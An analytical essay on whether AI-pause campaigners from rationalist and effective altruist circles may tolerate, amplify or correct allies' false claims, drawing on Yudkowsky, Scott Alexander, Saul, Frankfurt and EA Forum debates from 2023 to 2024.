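# Honesty and allies' false arguments in the campaign to pause AI

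## The question and the honesty norms behind it

Pause advocates campaign to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Many do so because of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They have allies who complain instead that AI companies take artists' work, that data centres use too much water and power, that chatbots will destroy jobs, or that the whole industry runs on hype. Pause advocates usually think some of these complaints are sound and others are false or overstated. Many pause advocates come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which have argued since 2023 over what honesty requires of them when an ally's claim is false but useful.

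Suppose such an advocate is at a rally against a planned data centre. A speaker tells the crowd that the building will leave the town's taps dry within a year, and the crowd cheers. The advocate has read the planning application, knows that the site will reuse most of its cooling water, and thinks the claim false. She would still like the data centre stopped, for reasons that have nothing to do with water. She might do any of five things, listed here in rising order of involvement:

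1. Silence. She leaves the claim uncorrected.
2. Shared platform. She marches with the speaker, signs the same petition or speaks from the same stage, without making the claim herself.
3. Selective emphasis. When her turn comes she talks about residents' electricity bills, which she does expect to rise, although bills are not why she came.
4. Amplification. She posts a clip of the speech to her followers with the words "everyone should hear this".
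5. Assertion. She takes the microphone and tells the crowd herself that the taps will run dry.

The assertion is a lie on almost any account. The post comes close to one, because although she has stated nothing about water, she chose to send her followers something that will probably leave them with a belief she thinks is false. Her talk about bills is entirely true, and if it misleads anyone, it misleads them about her motives. Sharing a stage commits her to the demand on the banner, but how far it commits her to the other speeches depends on what people infer from a line-up of speakers. Silence is the hardest to judge, because so much depends on who is silent. Someone in a crowd of two thousand has no practical way to correct a speaker, but a hydrologist whom the organisers invited to take questions does. The hydrologist's silence may be worse than a colleague's candid speech about bills,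 even though the colleague is more involved and so ranks higher on the scale.

Disclosure, which means telling the audience where one's own reasons differ from an ally's, changes some of these verdicts. The advocate could say that she is there because she fears losing control of these systems, and that she thinks the water claim is wrong but still wants the project stopped. She would then no longer be silent, and her presence on the stage would not imply that she agrees with the claim. Adding a sentence about her main worry would also fix the speech about bills, and posting a clip with a correction attached is no longer amplification. Disclosure cannot justify asserting the false claim herself, since she can't sensibly tell a crowd that the taps will run dry and add that she doesn't believe it. Disclosure may also lose her the crowd's goodwill, and how much a campaign loses or gains from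 it is an empirical question.

### Who the campaigners are

The rationalists are a loose community that formed around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on bias and clear thinking, which he began publishing in the 2000s. Yudkowsky was also among the first to argue at length that an AI much more capable than humans might kill everyone. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out where money or a career does the most good. Some fund malaria nets, some work for farm animals, and some try to prevent catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Both communities are divided over a pause, and many people in each oppose one. According to the EA Forum's *PauseAI* entry, the organisation PauseAI advocates a global moratorium on AI development. It welcomes supporters whatever their reasons. Holly Elmore, an effective altruist by background, founded PauseAI US.

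Many people in these circles like technology. Rationalists have long hoped for cures for ageing and for a benevolent superhuman AI, and effective altruists tend to credit vaccines, better crops and economic growth with much of the fall in world poverty. A pause advocate from these circles may well want more nuclear power stations and gene-edited crops, but make an exception for AI because she thinks it could end in disaster. She is therefore an awkward ally for people who distrust industry in general. Some of the claims she hears at a rally will resemble claims she has spent years disputing on other subjects.

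### Soldiers and corrupted hardware

The advocate may feel that contradicting the speaker would be a betrayal. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that "Arguments are soldiers". Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to favour the enemy, and criticising an argument from their own side is like stabbing their troops in the back. Yudkowsky attributed this to evolution. Being on the wrong side of a political quarrel could get our ancestors killed, so people still argue about the minimum wage as if their lives depended on it. He treated this explanation as obvious and gave no evidence for it, but one can recognise the behaviour without accepting the explanation.

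His advice was narrower than his slogan. He wanted people who teach reasoning to avoid examples from current politics and gratuitous digs at the other party. He objected to a stock puzzle from AI research in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. He thought it would annoy Republican students and distract everyone from the logic. He said explicitly that he was not telling people to be apolitical, and he set no rule for campaigners. The advocate at the rally can still learn from him that her sense of treachery is evidence about her loyalties, not about the water.

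Listeners have the same reflex. The economist Robin Hanson proposed shops that would sell products the government bans. Yudkowsky listed some excellent arguments for the idea, but added that some poor mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. People thought he was arguing for regulation. As he explained in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), he was only making a prediction, and he saw no reason why a good policy should have only good effects. Likewise, a crowd that hears "your water is safe" will take the speaker to support the data centre. This is a real drawback of correcting an ally, and a reason to state the shared demand at the same time. The lesson also applies to the advocate's own thinking, since if every argument for a pause looks good to her, she has probably stopped weighing them.

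None of this yet explains why she shouldn't lie. If a false claim about taps made a pause more likely, and a pause made human extinction less likely, simple arithmetic would seem to favour making the claim. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a reason to distrust such arithmetic when humans do it. He argued that people evolved to believe they are acting for the good of the group while other parts of their psychology steer the act towards their own benefit. His main example is a revolutionary who sincerely thinks he should take power for everyone's sake. Someone who runs on such "corrupted hardware" cannot treat the feeling that a lie or a coup would help everyone as good evidence that it would. Yudkowsky therefore proposed the odd-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

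This is still reasoning about consequences, one level up. Yudkowsky did not think the prohibitions sacred, and he allowed that a well-designed AI without the human tendency to self-deception might rightly kill one person to save five. He thought the world does sometimes force such choices on people, so he called it a dodge to reply that no human can ever be as certain of the facts as philosophers stipulate in that dilemma.

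Yudkowsky's examples were murder and the seizure of power, so applying his argument to a campaigner's fib is an inference, though it seems a fair one, up to a point. An advocate who repeats the water claim gets cheers, followers and perhaps donations, so she has the kind of private interest he warned about. The stakes make the problem worse, because almost any lie will seem justified when weighed against extinction, and a calculation that approves nearly everything gives little guidance. But self-interest can also favour correction. A rationalist who scolds an ally in public may lose the crowd but win the admiration of other rationalists, who are the people she socializes with. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of whichever option flatters the advocate.

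### Asymmetric weapons

Some people think such scruples are self-defeating. In *Lying for the Cause* (2014), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted a commenter named Arthur, who complained that the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander would rather debate evil people with statistics than fight them. Arthur said Alexander even got angry at people who shared his conclusions but were ready to back them with "war and fire". On this view, politics is a fight in which the other side will use whatever works, and a movement that refuses to do the same will lose.

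Alexander (2017), in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, gave what has become the standard rationalist answer, though he was responding to the journalist Tim Harford, who doubted that facts persuade, and the left-wing writer Nathan Robinson, who wanted more rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander calls reasoned argument an asymmetric weapon, meaning a method that works better for those who are right. Under good conditions, the side with the truth can cite stronger evidence and more experts, and the other side cannot match it by trying harder. Violence is symmetric because a bad person can punch as hard as a good one. Moving documentaries and stirring speeches are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. A movement that relies on symmetric weapons wins when it happens to have the better film-makers,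 which Alexander calls winning "by coincidence".

A false claim about water is at best a symmetric weapon, because an AI company can invent a comforting falsehood as easily as a campaigner can invent a frightening one, and can pay to spread it. The campaigner may also be wrong about AI. Alexander tells a parable about a psychiatrist, Sally, whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. They agree that both will take the medication, and it works. Alexander gives two endings, one in which the patient recovers and one in which Sally does. Arguing honestly similarly tests an advocate's own view of AI, and she learns nothing about whether a pause is a good idea if she wins with a false claim about water instead.

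People who cite the essay as an argument against campaigning tend to leave out how much it permits. Alexander says that people should use their symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will, and that he would shoot Stalin given the chance. He objects to mistaking such methods for a long-term solution. The kind of debate he has in mind also needs two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience to impress. A rally meets almost none of those conditions. By his standards, chants, placards and speeches about electricity bills are rhetoric, which he permits.

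His evidence that argument works is only suggestive. When he published a case against Donald Trump on his blog, several Trump supporters commented that it had moved them a little, though not enough to change their vote. They were readers of a long-form blog who chose to reply, so they don't represent the public. He also calculated that persuading 2% of people would have flipped three of the previous four US presidential elections. That shows small shifts can matter, but not that argument produces them.

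He discusses research on whether corrections work. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported a "backfire effect", in which people cling harder to a false belief after someone corrects it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried to replicate the effect and found the opposite. The four then ran a larger study together and found that in most cases corrections did not backfire. So the advocate cannot justify her silence by saying that correcting people only entrenches them.

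### Lying, misleading and bullshit

Yudkowsky's default rule of honesty, set out in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), is not to say what you believe to be literally false in a setting where people will probably go on thinking that you believe it. Jokes and quotations are exempt. He took the rule from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, where a wizard may keep the truth to himself, or tell it in subtle ways, but never states a falsehood. He thinks the rule is good for the soul. He also sees practical value in it, because people who have watched someone keep it can believe her when it matters, and because asking whether each sentence is actually true trains a person to notice her own half-truths.

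At the rally, this rule forbids little besides assertion. It allows staying silent, sharing the stage and giving the speech about bills. It might even allow the post, since a clip of someone else's speech is a sort of quotation. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, a 2019 reply by the rationalist writer Zack M. Davis, raises the related worry that avoiding literal falsehood achieves less than it seems to, because ordinary language is so ambiguous. A fluent campaigner can nearly always find a reading of her words on which she didn't lie. "AI is draining our water", for example, is true if "draining" means "using".

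*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is a true one that the speaker uses to lead people into a false belief. Saul, a philosopher of language, uses herself as an example. She would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics", while "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" is true but invites the same mistake. The speech about electricity bills may or may not be deliberately misleading. The advocate has deceived nobody if she chose bills because the crowd cares about them, but she is deliberately misleading the crowd if she chose them so that it would take her for a worried ratepayer and never suspect her views on extinction.

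How much that matters depends on whether misleading is any better than lying. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it isn't, outside a few special contexts. The two need not differ in intention or result, and, as Webber (2023) summarises her case, they hardly differ in the means used. Saul acknowledges that the opposite view is intuitive and has prominent defenders. They have at least one good reply, which is close to Yudkowsky's first point. If a speaker never asserts a falsehood, her audience can rely on what she asserts, even if they must watch what she implies. That reply has some force when the audience knows her rules. Residents at a rally do not know them, and someone who later finds that true sentences led her to a false belief is unlikely to feel better treated than if she had been lied to.

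Many people who repeat false claims at a rally probably aren't being deceitful, because they believe the claims or have never asked whether they are true. Saul uses the term "negligent falsehood" for a false claim that someone makes without taking enough care to check it. In her example, Fred, a public health official, remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are falling and announces it at a press conference. A bartender who says the same thing to a friend may have done nothing wrong. People in more responsible roles need to take more care, so a campaign's spokesperson, whose role is closer to the official's, needs to check claims more carefully than someone in the crowd.

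Saul adds that experts have a duty to correct falsehoods in their field, and to do it so that the corrections last. The political scientist Walter Mebane wrote in 2006 that a test based on Benford's law, a regularity in how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers, deserved to be taken seriously as a check for election fraud. After the 2020 US election, people applied the law to the first digits of Joe Biden's precinct totals, where it does not hold, and claimed to have found fraud. Although Mebane had said nothing false, he wrote a new paper within days to explain that those digits were no evidence of fraud. By the same standard, a pause advocate who is an AI researcher has more reason to correct an ally's false claim about AI than one about an aquifer.

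Frankfurt (2005) argues in *On Bullshit* that bullshit is worse for the truth than lying. A liar has to keep track of the facts to steer people away from them. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, so he says whatever suits his purpose and hides his indifference. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance because he wants people to think he is a patriot, not because he wants to deceive them about history. Frankfurt thinks bullshit is more dangerous because people who say whatever suits them may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are, which liars still need.

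Pause advocates are clearly at risk of this. Frankfurt observes that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they don't understand, and spokespeople for a broad campaign against AI have to talk about hydrology, labour economics and copyright. An advocate who shares the clip about the taps without wondering whether it is true has not lied and, strictly, has not amplified a claim she believes is false. But she may be further from honesty than an advocate who knows it is false and feels uneasy about sharing it.

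### The fugitives in the attic

The classic objection to a strict rule against lying is that honesty would sometimes be monstrous. If the Gestapo come to the door and ask whether there are Jews in the attic, nearly everyone, including very honest people, thinks one should lie. Yudkowsky agrees, and he shows why refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem. Saying "I can neither confirm nor deny that" protects a secret only if one also says it whenever there is nothing to hide, and no one can live like that. The Gestapo wouldn't accept that answer anyway. A pause advocate can go further and argue that if a lie is right when it saves one family, it is hard to see why it would be wrong when it might help save everyone.

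Yudkowsky replies with a code he calls meta-honesty. Under it, people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should answer truthfully when asked in what circumstances they would lie. He insists that this is no "escape hatch" that makes a lie acceptable merely because the speaker would admit to being the sort of person who tells it. The speaker must also be willing to defend every exception in public, as a case where even a very honest person ought to lie. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the code would work in practice, and worried that people would hear only the permission to lie.

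Lying to protect a fugitive in the attic passes that test easily. Someone can announce publicly that she would lie to the Gestapo to do so, and decent people will trust her as much as before. If the advocate announced that she repeats false claims about water whenever they might help bring about a pause, her listeners would have to discount what she says about water. They would also have good reason to discount what she says about extinction, since she would have told them that the size of the danger is her reason for lying. The two lies also deceive different people. The Gestapo officer means to use the truth to kill, whereas the residents are the people whose support she is asking for, and they need accurate beliefs about their own water supply. The lie to the officer also works within a minute, while the claim about water would have to survive years of scrutiny before it contributed to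 a pause, if it ever did.

The code is less decisive about silence. An advocate can say in public, without much embarrassment, that she does not correct every mistake she hears at a rally, but her audience may judge her more harshly than she expects. *The surprising costs of silence*, a paper Yudkowsky quotes, reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants on well-meant lies and omissions. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie. The people deceived often thought the reverse, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. The experiments concerned deception meant to benefit its target, so they do not settle how a crowd would judge an advocate who let a false alarm stand. They do suggest that she may think she did nothing wrong when her audience would disagree.

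## Early disputes among pause advocates, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, when the campaign for a pause still had few outside allies, two of its supporters accused their own colleagues of dishonesty. They were Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour, who worked with him there. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* describes reasoning they often heard when they talked to people about a halt. These people held that stopping work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work) would be best, but that nobody would agree to it. Anyone who called for it anyway would look extreme, and officials would stop listening to her more modest proposals. She should therefore, they reasoned, promote the modest proposals and be tactical about the rest, without ever saying anything false.

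Leahy and Gabe called this lying. They held that people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, regardless of what they intend or how it feels. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to continue building larger models only while its safeguards keep up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that promoted these policies, presented them as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used them to make a moratorium sound like the most extreme version of an extreme position. According to Leahy and Gabe, many safety people loudly praised these policies while privately thinking that a saner world would have stopped already.

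Leahy and Gabe's practical argument was about coordination. If forty experts want a halt but most keep quiet so that officials will go on taking their calls, an official who asks around might find only three who say so in public, and conclude that the field rejects the idea. Leahy and Gabe said they kept running into this, with people telling them that they were a minority voice and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to carry on. Silence also makes it harder to speak up, because a call for a halt looks odder when few others have made one. People who stay quiet because they feel trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions treated as respectable, therefore help to hold it in place.

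Leahy and Gabe wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety work, to announce that a sane world would stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Under their plan, safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the statement, then the companies' leaders would, and people who agreed could start planning together. They admitted that whoever went first would suffer for it. They thought people should be honest even when it seemed to make disaster more likely, because politicking has more side effects than its practitioners expect and staff copy their leaders.

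The mechanism is plausible, since it requires only that people misjudge how many others agree with them. It is harder to say how strong the effect was in 2023, because Leahy and Gabe's evidence was their own conversations. They also said in an interview that trusting politicians and ordinary people to follow the argument can work remarkably well. That is encouraging, but they are not neutral judges of their own meetings.

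### The insiders' replies

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, for the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. He usually added that this would be costly and politically hard, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

Another commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of their targets, roughly estimated the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 35%. His estimate fell to 25% if the US president ordered a pause on scaling in 2024, to 5% if the law created a good regulator that required something like responsible scaling policies, and to 3% if the world agreed to stop all AI-related progress, including the manufacture of new chips, for ten years or more. He had not thought hard about the numbers, and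 they partly reflect other sensible things that a world capable of such an agreement would probably be doing.

Someone with those odds can honestly campaign for the regulator. She would also have to agree that a saner world would stop, since 3% is lower than 5%. But if she said only that, many listeners would think she favoured the presidential order, which she considers far less useful. So the sentence that Leahy and Gabe wanted everyone to say could also mislead. A third commenter suggested a better rule, that people should say both what they would ideally like and what they are currently pushing for. This disclosure would have addressed most of the complaint.

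On the EA Forum copy of Leahy and Gabe's post, the most popular reply attacked their definition of lying. The commenter granted that hiding one's beliefs can be misleading and perhaps dishonest, but said most people don't call it a lie. He thought stretching the word forced opponents to defend a loaded term instead of a policy. He also saw nothing dishonest in supporting a second-best measure. For example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage could campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided she didn't deny elsewhere that she wanted $20. Another user complained that the forum often picked at the style of unpopular posts to avoid their substance. The first commenter replied that he had nothing useful to say about the substance, and that loaded definitions make it harder for anyone to find the truth.

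The definition is also too broad. One commenter gave the example of a man who takes iron supplements once a week and never mentions it. People wrongly assume he doesn't take them, but nobody would call him a liar. The commenter cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. An omission misleads when the audience would expect to hear the omitted information. A senator asking an expert about AI expects to be told about extinction if the expert thinks it likely, but a stranger on a train doesn't.

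That makes the situation in Washington the hard case. One commenter had interviewed a number of policy people while assessing grants. He guessed that many of them argued for regulation by citing AI-designed biological weapons, although they worried more about an AI takeover. He did not think they were lying, because they did believe in the weapons risk, but he was alarmed that the people best placed to give a serious warning had decided not to. They also discouraged others. If enthusiastic newcomers pitch a policy badly, staffers laugh at them afterwards, and a better-prepared group that brings the same idea six months later finds that people already think it silly. Insiders therefore wanted newcomers to have tact and experience. He suspected that this pressured everyone to sound alike.

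He would have called it a lie if such people played down the takeover risk when asked directly. Another commenter offered what he thought was an example from a committee hearing, where Senator Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said that he didn't know, that it was a difficult question, and that outside tests and audits would be useful either way. The commenter thought this a poor summary of what Matheny believed. Someone else replied that it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. On the evidence in the thread, that reply was right, because none of them could show what Matheny believed, and plenty of well-informed people would give the same answer sincerely. But the exchange does show that the rule "I would tell them if they asked" gives an audience little protection.

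habryka and OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, ended up in much the same place. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to make a similar complaint herself. She still agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty costlier for everyone else. But she had since moved to Washington, which made her more sympathetic to people who work with government, and the words "lying" and "cowardice" seemed off to her. Leahy and Gabe's phrase "lying for personal gain" has the same trouble. A person who seeks influence in order to prevent a disaster may be fooling herself, but most readers will think that the phrase accuses her of feathering her nest, and Leahy and Gabe had no evidence of that. By their own definition, a description that predictably gives readers a false idea of someone's motives is a lie.

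### The same standard among allies

Gabe's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, is more careful. He defined a lie as "anti-information", or communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes omissions, misdirection and accidents. He allowed exceptions for a murderer at the door, bluffing games and prying questions about someone's private life. He thought people who lie should face some consequences from those around them, because a group that never objects teaches its members that lying works, but he did not want anyone insulted or expelled. He did not think friends should constantly correct each other, but he wanted extremely high standards in public argument about human extinction.

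The same reasoning applies to the rally against the data centre. The advocate who shares the clip about dry taps is spreading anti-information. So is the one who talks about electricity bills to pass for a worried ratepayer. She is doing what the Washington staff do when they lead with biological weapons, and the difference in their roles doesn't matter. A pause advocate who has demanded that Christiano say publicly what he wants cannot consistently hide her own reasons from a hall full of residents.

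Silence about the taps is less clearly a lie. Leahy and Gabe's insiders were hiding their own opinion on the central question, whereas the advocate is leaving someone else's claim about a side issue uncorrected. Under Gabe's definition, her silence is a lie only if people will take it for agreement, as they would the silence of the hydrologist the organisers invited. She can't justify it by saying that a correction would lose her the residents' goodwill. Leahy and Gabe rejected that excuse when it came from insiders who wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies.

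An ally's sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. Gabe described how a group can lead an honest member to spread falsehoods. Newcomers raise objections, mostly naive but a few good. Addressing the good ones would require the group to change, so established members find replies that are just adequate, and over the years they collect the ones that work best. The next newcomer hears a well-rehearsed answer to every doubt, decides that the group has thought of everything, and repeats its views in good faith. A coalition against AI could easily develop this habit. Someone who questions the figure for water use might hear that the companies hide their data, that the true figure could be worse, and that raising doubts only helps the industry. These replies might all be reasonable, but they wouldn't make the figure correct.

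Gabe's advice to argue in public applies better to opponents than to allies. He warned that an opponent who hears a good objection in private gets to practice and will have an answer ready next time. That practice is good for an ally. A speaker who learns in private that her claim about the taps is wrong can drop it before a journalist finds out, without being humiliated. A public correction makes sense if she keeps repeating the claim or if the crowd is about to act on it.

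The tone of a correction matters too, as pause advocates found when they applied the standard to one another. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore described crying in a bathroom at what should have been a celebration because someone had accused her of misleading the press and the EA community, at least somewhat deliberately. She acknowledged a mistake and said it had scared her, but she resented the suggestion of bad faith and words such as "deceptive". This is only her account. Still, a campaigner who could quickly fix a false statement may argue instead if she is accused of deceit. Gabe's broad use of "lie" makes it easy to accuse people of deceit when one means only to correct them.

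### Miller and Rudolf on mass protest

In spring 2024 the argument moved from what insiders should say to whom campaigners should march with. Joseph Miller, a PauseAI campaigner, published *Why I'm doing PauseAI* shortly before protests planned for eight cities. He put the chance that GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, would kill everyone at around 1 in 10,000, but said nobody could rule it out. He also thought that technical safety work was unlikely to be ready for GPT-5's successor and that governments were aiming too low. His backup plan was mass protest, which he said needed no new ideas and nobody's permission. He argued that small protests now would help prepare for a time when people saw AI as a threat to their jobs.

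Miller wanted AI protesters to become as organised as the American sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist and then got phone calls for five weeks. Some callers said they made pumps or boxes for sugar producers, and mayors called about local employers. The story does not support tolerating false claims, because as far as anyone can tell the suppliers were telling the truth about their businesses.

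In the comments, a man who had attended a protest against Meta said he might go to others if the demands were reasonable and the protesters didn't complain much about lost jobs or copyrighted training data. Miller answered that marches limited to the well-informed would be small, because most of the public cares far more about jobs and similar worries than about existential risk. He said pause advocates could have the most scrupulous protest movement in history and find it, by his guess, ten times harder to recruit, or they could form alliances with groups they disagreed with. He also raised an objection to his own view, which was that a big movement that doesn't understand the problem will at some point want the wrong thing. He thought a pause was a large and stable enough target to survive this, but said he was quite uncertain and asked for opinions.

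A commenter named Rudolf thought pause advocates should keep strict epistemic norms, meaning shared rules for honest assertion, fair argument and correcting errors. He doubted that looser norms would be more effective, and his main example was environmentalism. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power, which produces very little carbon dioxide, and against genetically modified crops, some of which can reduce the harm farming does. Rudolf blamed bad epistemics for both campaigns, and was unsure whether the movement had done more good than harm, despite its many successes.

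He did not justify that last judgement, and a defender of environmentalism could cite cleaner air and rivers, among many other benefits. His narrower point holds up better, that the environmentalists' mistakes changed what they demanded, so they spent years obstructing things that served their own aims. False claims by a pause advocate's allies are most dangerous when they change the allies' demands in the same way. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use has no reason to object once the developer installs a cooling system that uses hardly any.

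Rudolf's other model was RAND, whose sober and highly selected staff greatly influenced American nuclear strategy. He asked whether pause advocates wanted more insiders and thoughtful writers in a field that people took seriously, or more loud activists in the street. But RAND began as an adviser to the US Air Force, which wanted its advice, while nobody in 2024 was paying pause advocates to tell the AI companies to stop. RAND's record shows that careful people can gain influence, but not that they used it well. The comparison is also awkward because the commenter who thought insiders were evasive had picked RAND's own head as his example. charlieh943, who was studying protests against genetically modified crops, proposed the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a closer comparison. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded it to warn the public about their own invention, much as some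 AI researchers now join protests against theirs. They combined expertise with open alarm, which suggests that Rudolf's choice between insiders and street activists was too stark.

His best argument was that a campaign run on slogans and outrage attracts people who are good at those things. They become its organisers and choose its next methods, and careful people drift away. He urged Miller to think hard before "summoning forces you can't control", by which he meant both superhuman AI and charismatic activists. He also appealed to Scott Alexander's idea of asymmetric weapons, and admitted that his attachment to reasoned argument was partly aesthetic.

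Miller had already conceded much of this. When another commenter said that people could support PauseAI now and withdraw later, Rudolf replied that some movements can't be stopped once they start. Miller agreed, and said a main point of his essay was that anyone who supported PauseAI today might unleash a force they couldn't control tomorrow. He argued that the alternative was worse, because the companies were already gambling with everyone's lives, and he accused Rudolf of status-quo bias. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is safe, but it doesn't help to decide between a careful protest movement and a careless one, which was Rudolf's question.

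Miller countered the example of environmentalism with the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement, Gay Pride, and the case of the American XL Bully, a type of dog that Britain had just restricted. The four movements fit Rudolf's theory fairly well. He had said that protest works best against simple and widespread political oppression, such as slavery and the denial of the vote. The movements were certainly emotional, but their central claims were true, and they didn't need to invent cruelties because real ones were easy to find. Their success shows that a mass movement can win, which Rudolf had not denied, but it provides very little evidence about whether letting false claims pass helps.

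There was little better evidence on protest and technology. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) looked at past attempts to restrain technologies, but Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case and warned readers that he had taken part in AI protests himself. He estimated that protests made Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons in the early 1990s 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. A modest effect on something so important would be worth having, but we can't tell from such brief research how much honesty contributed to it.

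Miller next argued that AI is an easier subject than climate change. He said people need only grasp that it is dangerous to create something smarter than yourself, and that the policy is harder to distort than a goal like "environmental justice" because it is in the organisation's name. He also thought a pause would require almost nobody to give anything up. The name helps by giving artists and safety researchers the same thing to chant, but it doesn't specify what should pause. The commenter who gave the rough odds had already pointed out in 2023 that stopping a few companies from training larger models is very different from shutting down the chip industry, and he thought the first might do little good.

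The name also leaves open when a pause should end. Miller said he could accept a new model if the chance that it would cause extinction was about 1 in 10,000. An illustrator might be content with royalties, and a call-centre worker with a guarantee of her job. Miller's "stable target" is therefore stable only until someone offers his allies terms they accept. If a government offered both the royalties and the guarantee, the coalition would lose two of its three members and Miller would be no safer.

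Someone else in the thread objected that Rudolf kept talking about the long run when there might not be one. PauseAI's founders had started it because they expected dangerous AI soon. This argument from short timelines is a serious one. Most of the harm Rudolf feared arrives slowly, as a movement loses its credibility or fills up with the wrong people, while big crowds might put pressure on a government this year. If people have only a few years left, it seems foolish to protect the movement's reputation for later.

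But if the campaign won a pause next year, it would have to defend that pause for years against companies with a strong incentive to look for weak points, so its long-term credibility would still matter. False claims can also be exposed quickly, since a local reporter can check a planning application in an afternoon. Miller's own plan was to build a small movement now and have it ready when public alarm arrived, which only works if people still trust the movement by then. Short timelines are a good reason to start campaigning early and accept imperfect allies, but a much weaker reason to leave those allies' false claims uncorrected.

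Miller thought PauseAI's leaders could stay honest and still appeal widely. He expected most people to be fine with a leader who said that she cared mostly about extinction but wanted a coalition with artists who had lost work. This is disclosure again, and it is the most useful suggestion either man made. Miller offered no evidence that allies would accept it, and he later remarked that AI safety people, his own side, favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings once they meet one. A leader's candour about her reasons also would not correct an ally's false statistic, which the audience could still believe even if the artists knew why she had joined them.

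Miller was less cautious about persuasion in general. He asked why no successful political campaign had ever run on good, nuanced policy arguments, and called the evidence overwhelming that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people. *Go Mobilize?*, a study by charlieh943, gives some support to a milder version of this claim. It recommended emphasising injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk don't mobilise the public. But its example of an injustice, that companies were pressing ahead without democratic consent, is both upsetting and true. Miller conflated emotional appeals with unreliable ones, as did Rudolf when he set reason against activism.

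The slip matters most in Miller's boldest claim. He wrote that institutions had ignored thoughtful arguments about pandemics long before COVID-19, and that an "emotional, epistemically questionable mass movement" for preparedness would probably have been very helpful. He may well be right about the emotion, but whether the questionable part would have helped depends on what the movement got wrong. If its members had wrongly believed that a plague was certain to arrive within two years, they might still have got masks stockpiled, though a finance minister would have had a good excuse to sell the masks once those years passed without one. If they had believed instead that laboratories invent diseases to sell vaccines, just as many people would have turned out, but they would have opposed the vaccines that later saved the most lives.

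So a campaign may survive an ally's exaggeration of a danger for a while, but a mistake about the danger's cause or remedy can misdirect a crowd. Miller's other examples, such as bad European monetary policy and early school start times, show that good arguments often lose for lack of political will, but they give no reason to think that bad arguments would have created it.

### Quality of argument as a reason to stay away

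By late 2024 some effective altruists saw the quality of PauseAI's arguments as a reason to keep their distance. In a November thread on the EA Forum, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one critic accused the organisation of copying the climate movement without understanding why it worked. He said climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them and AI safety had nothing comparable. He also feared that a coalition of artists' lobbyists, environmentalists and critics of technology would end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with existential risk, or would back rules that entrenched the largest companies. This is a more specific version of Rudolf's worry about losing control of a movement, because it names the unwanted policies.

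Another critic, Marcus Abramovitch, wished PauseAI's supporters were less certain about the probability of disaster and about whether a pause was good policy. He also wrote that they mainly protested and called people evil, such as Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When someone asked for evidence, he linked to a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Amodei was reckless. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody in the video called either man evil. Abramovitch agreed that he might have misremembered, but maintained that he was "at the very least directionally correct".

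People say much the same about the taps, arguing that the figure may be wrong but the claim points in the right direction because data centres do use water. Abramovitch was arguing for higher standards when he said it, and he did at least correct himself within the thread. Elverlin's correction was also good. It was one sentence long, addressed the claim and not the man, and didn't require him to change his mind about PauseAI.

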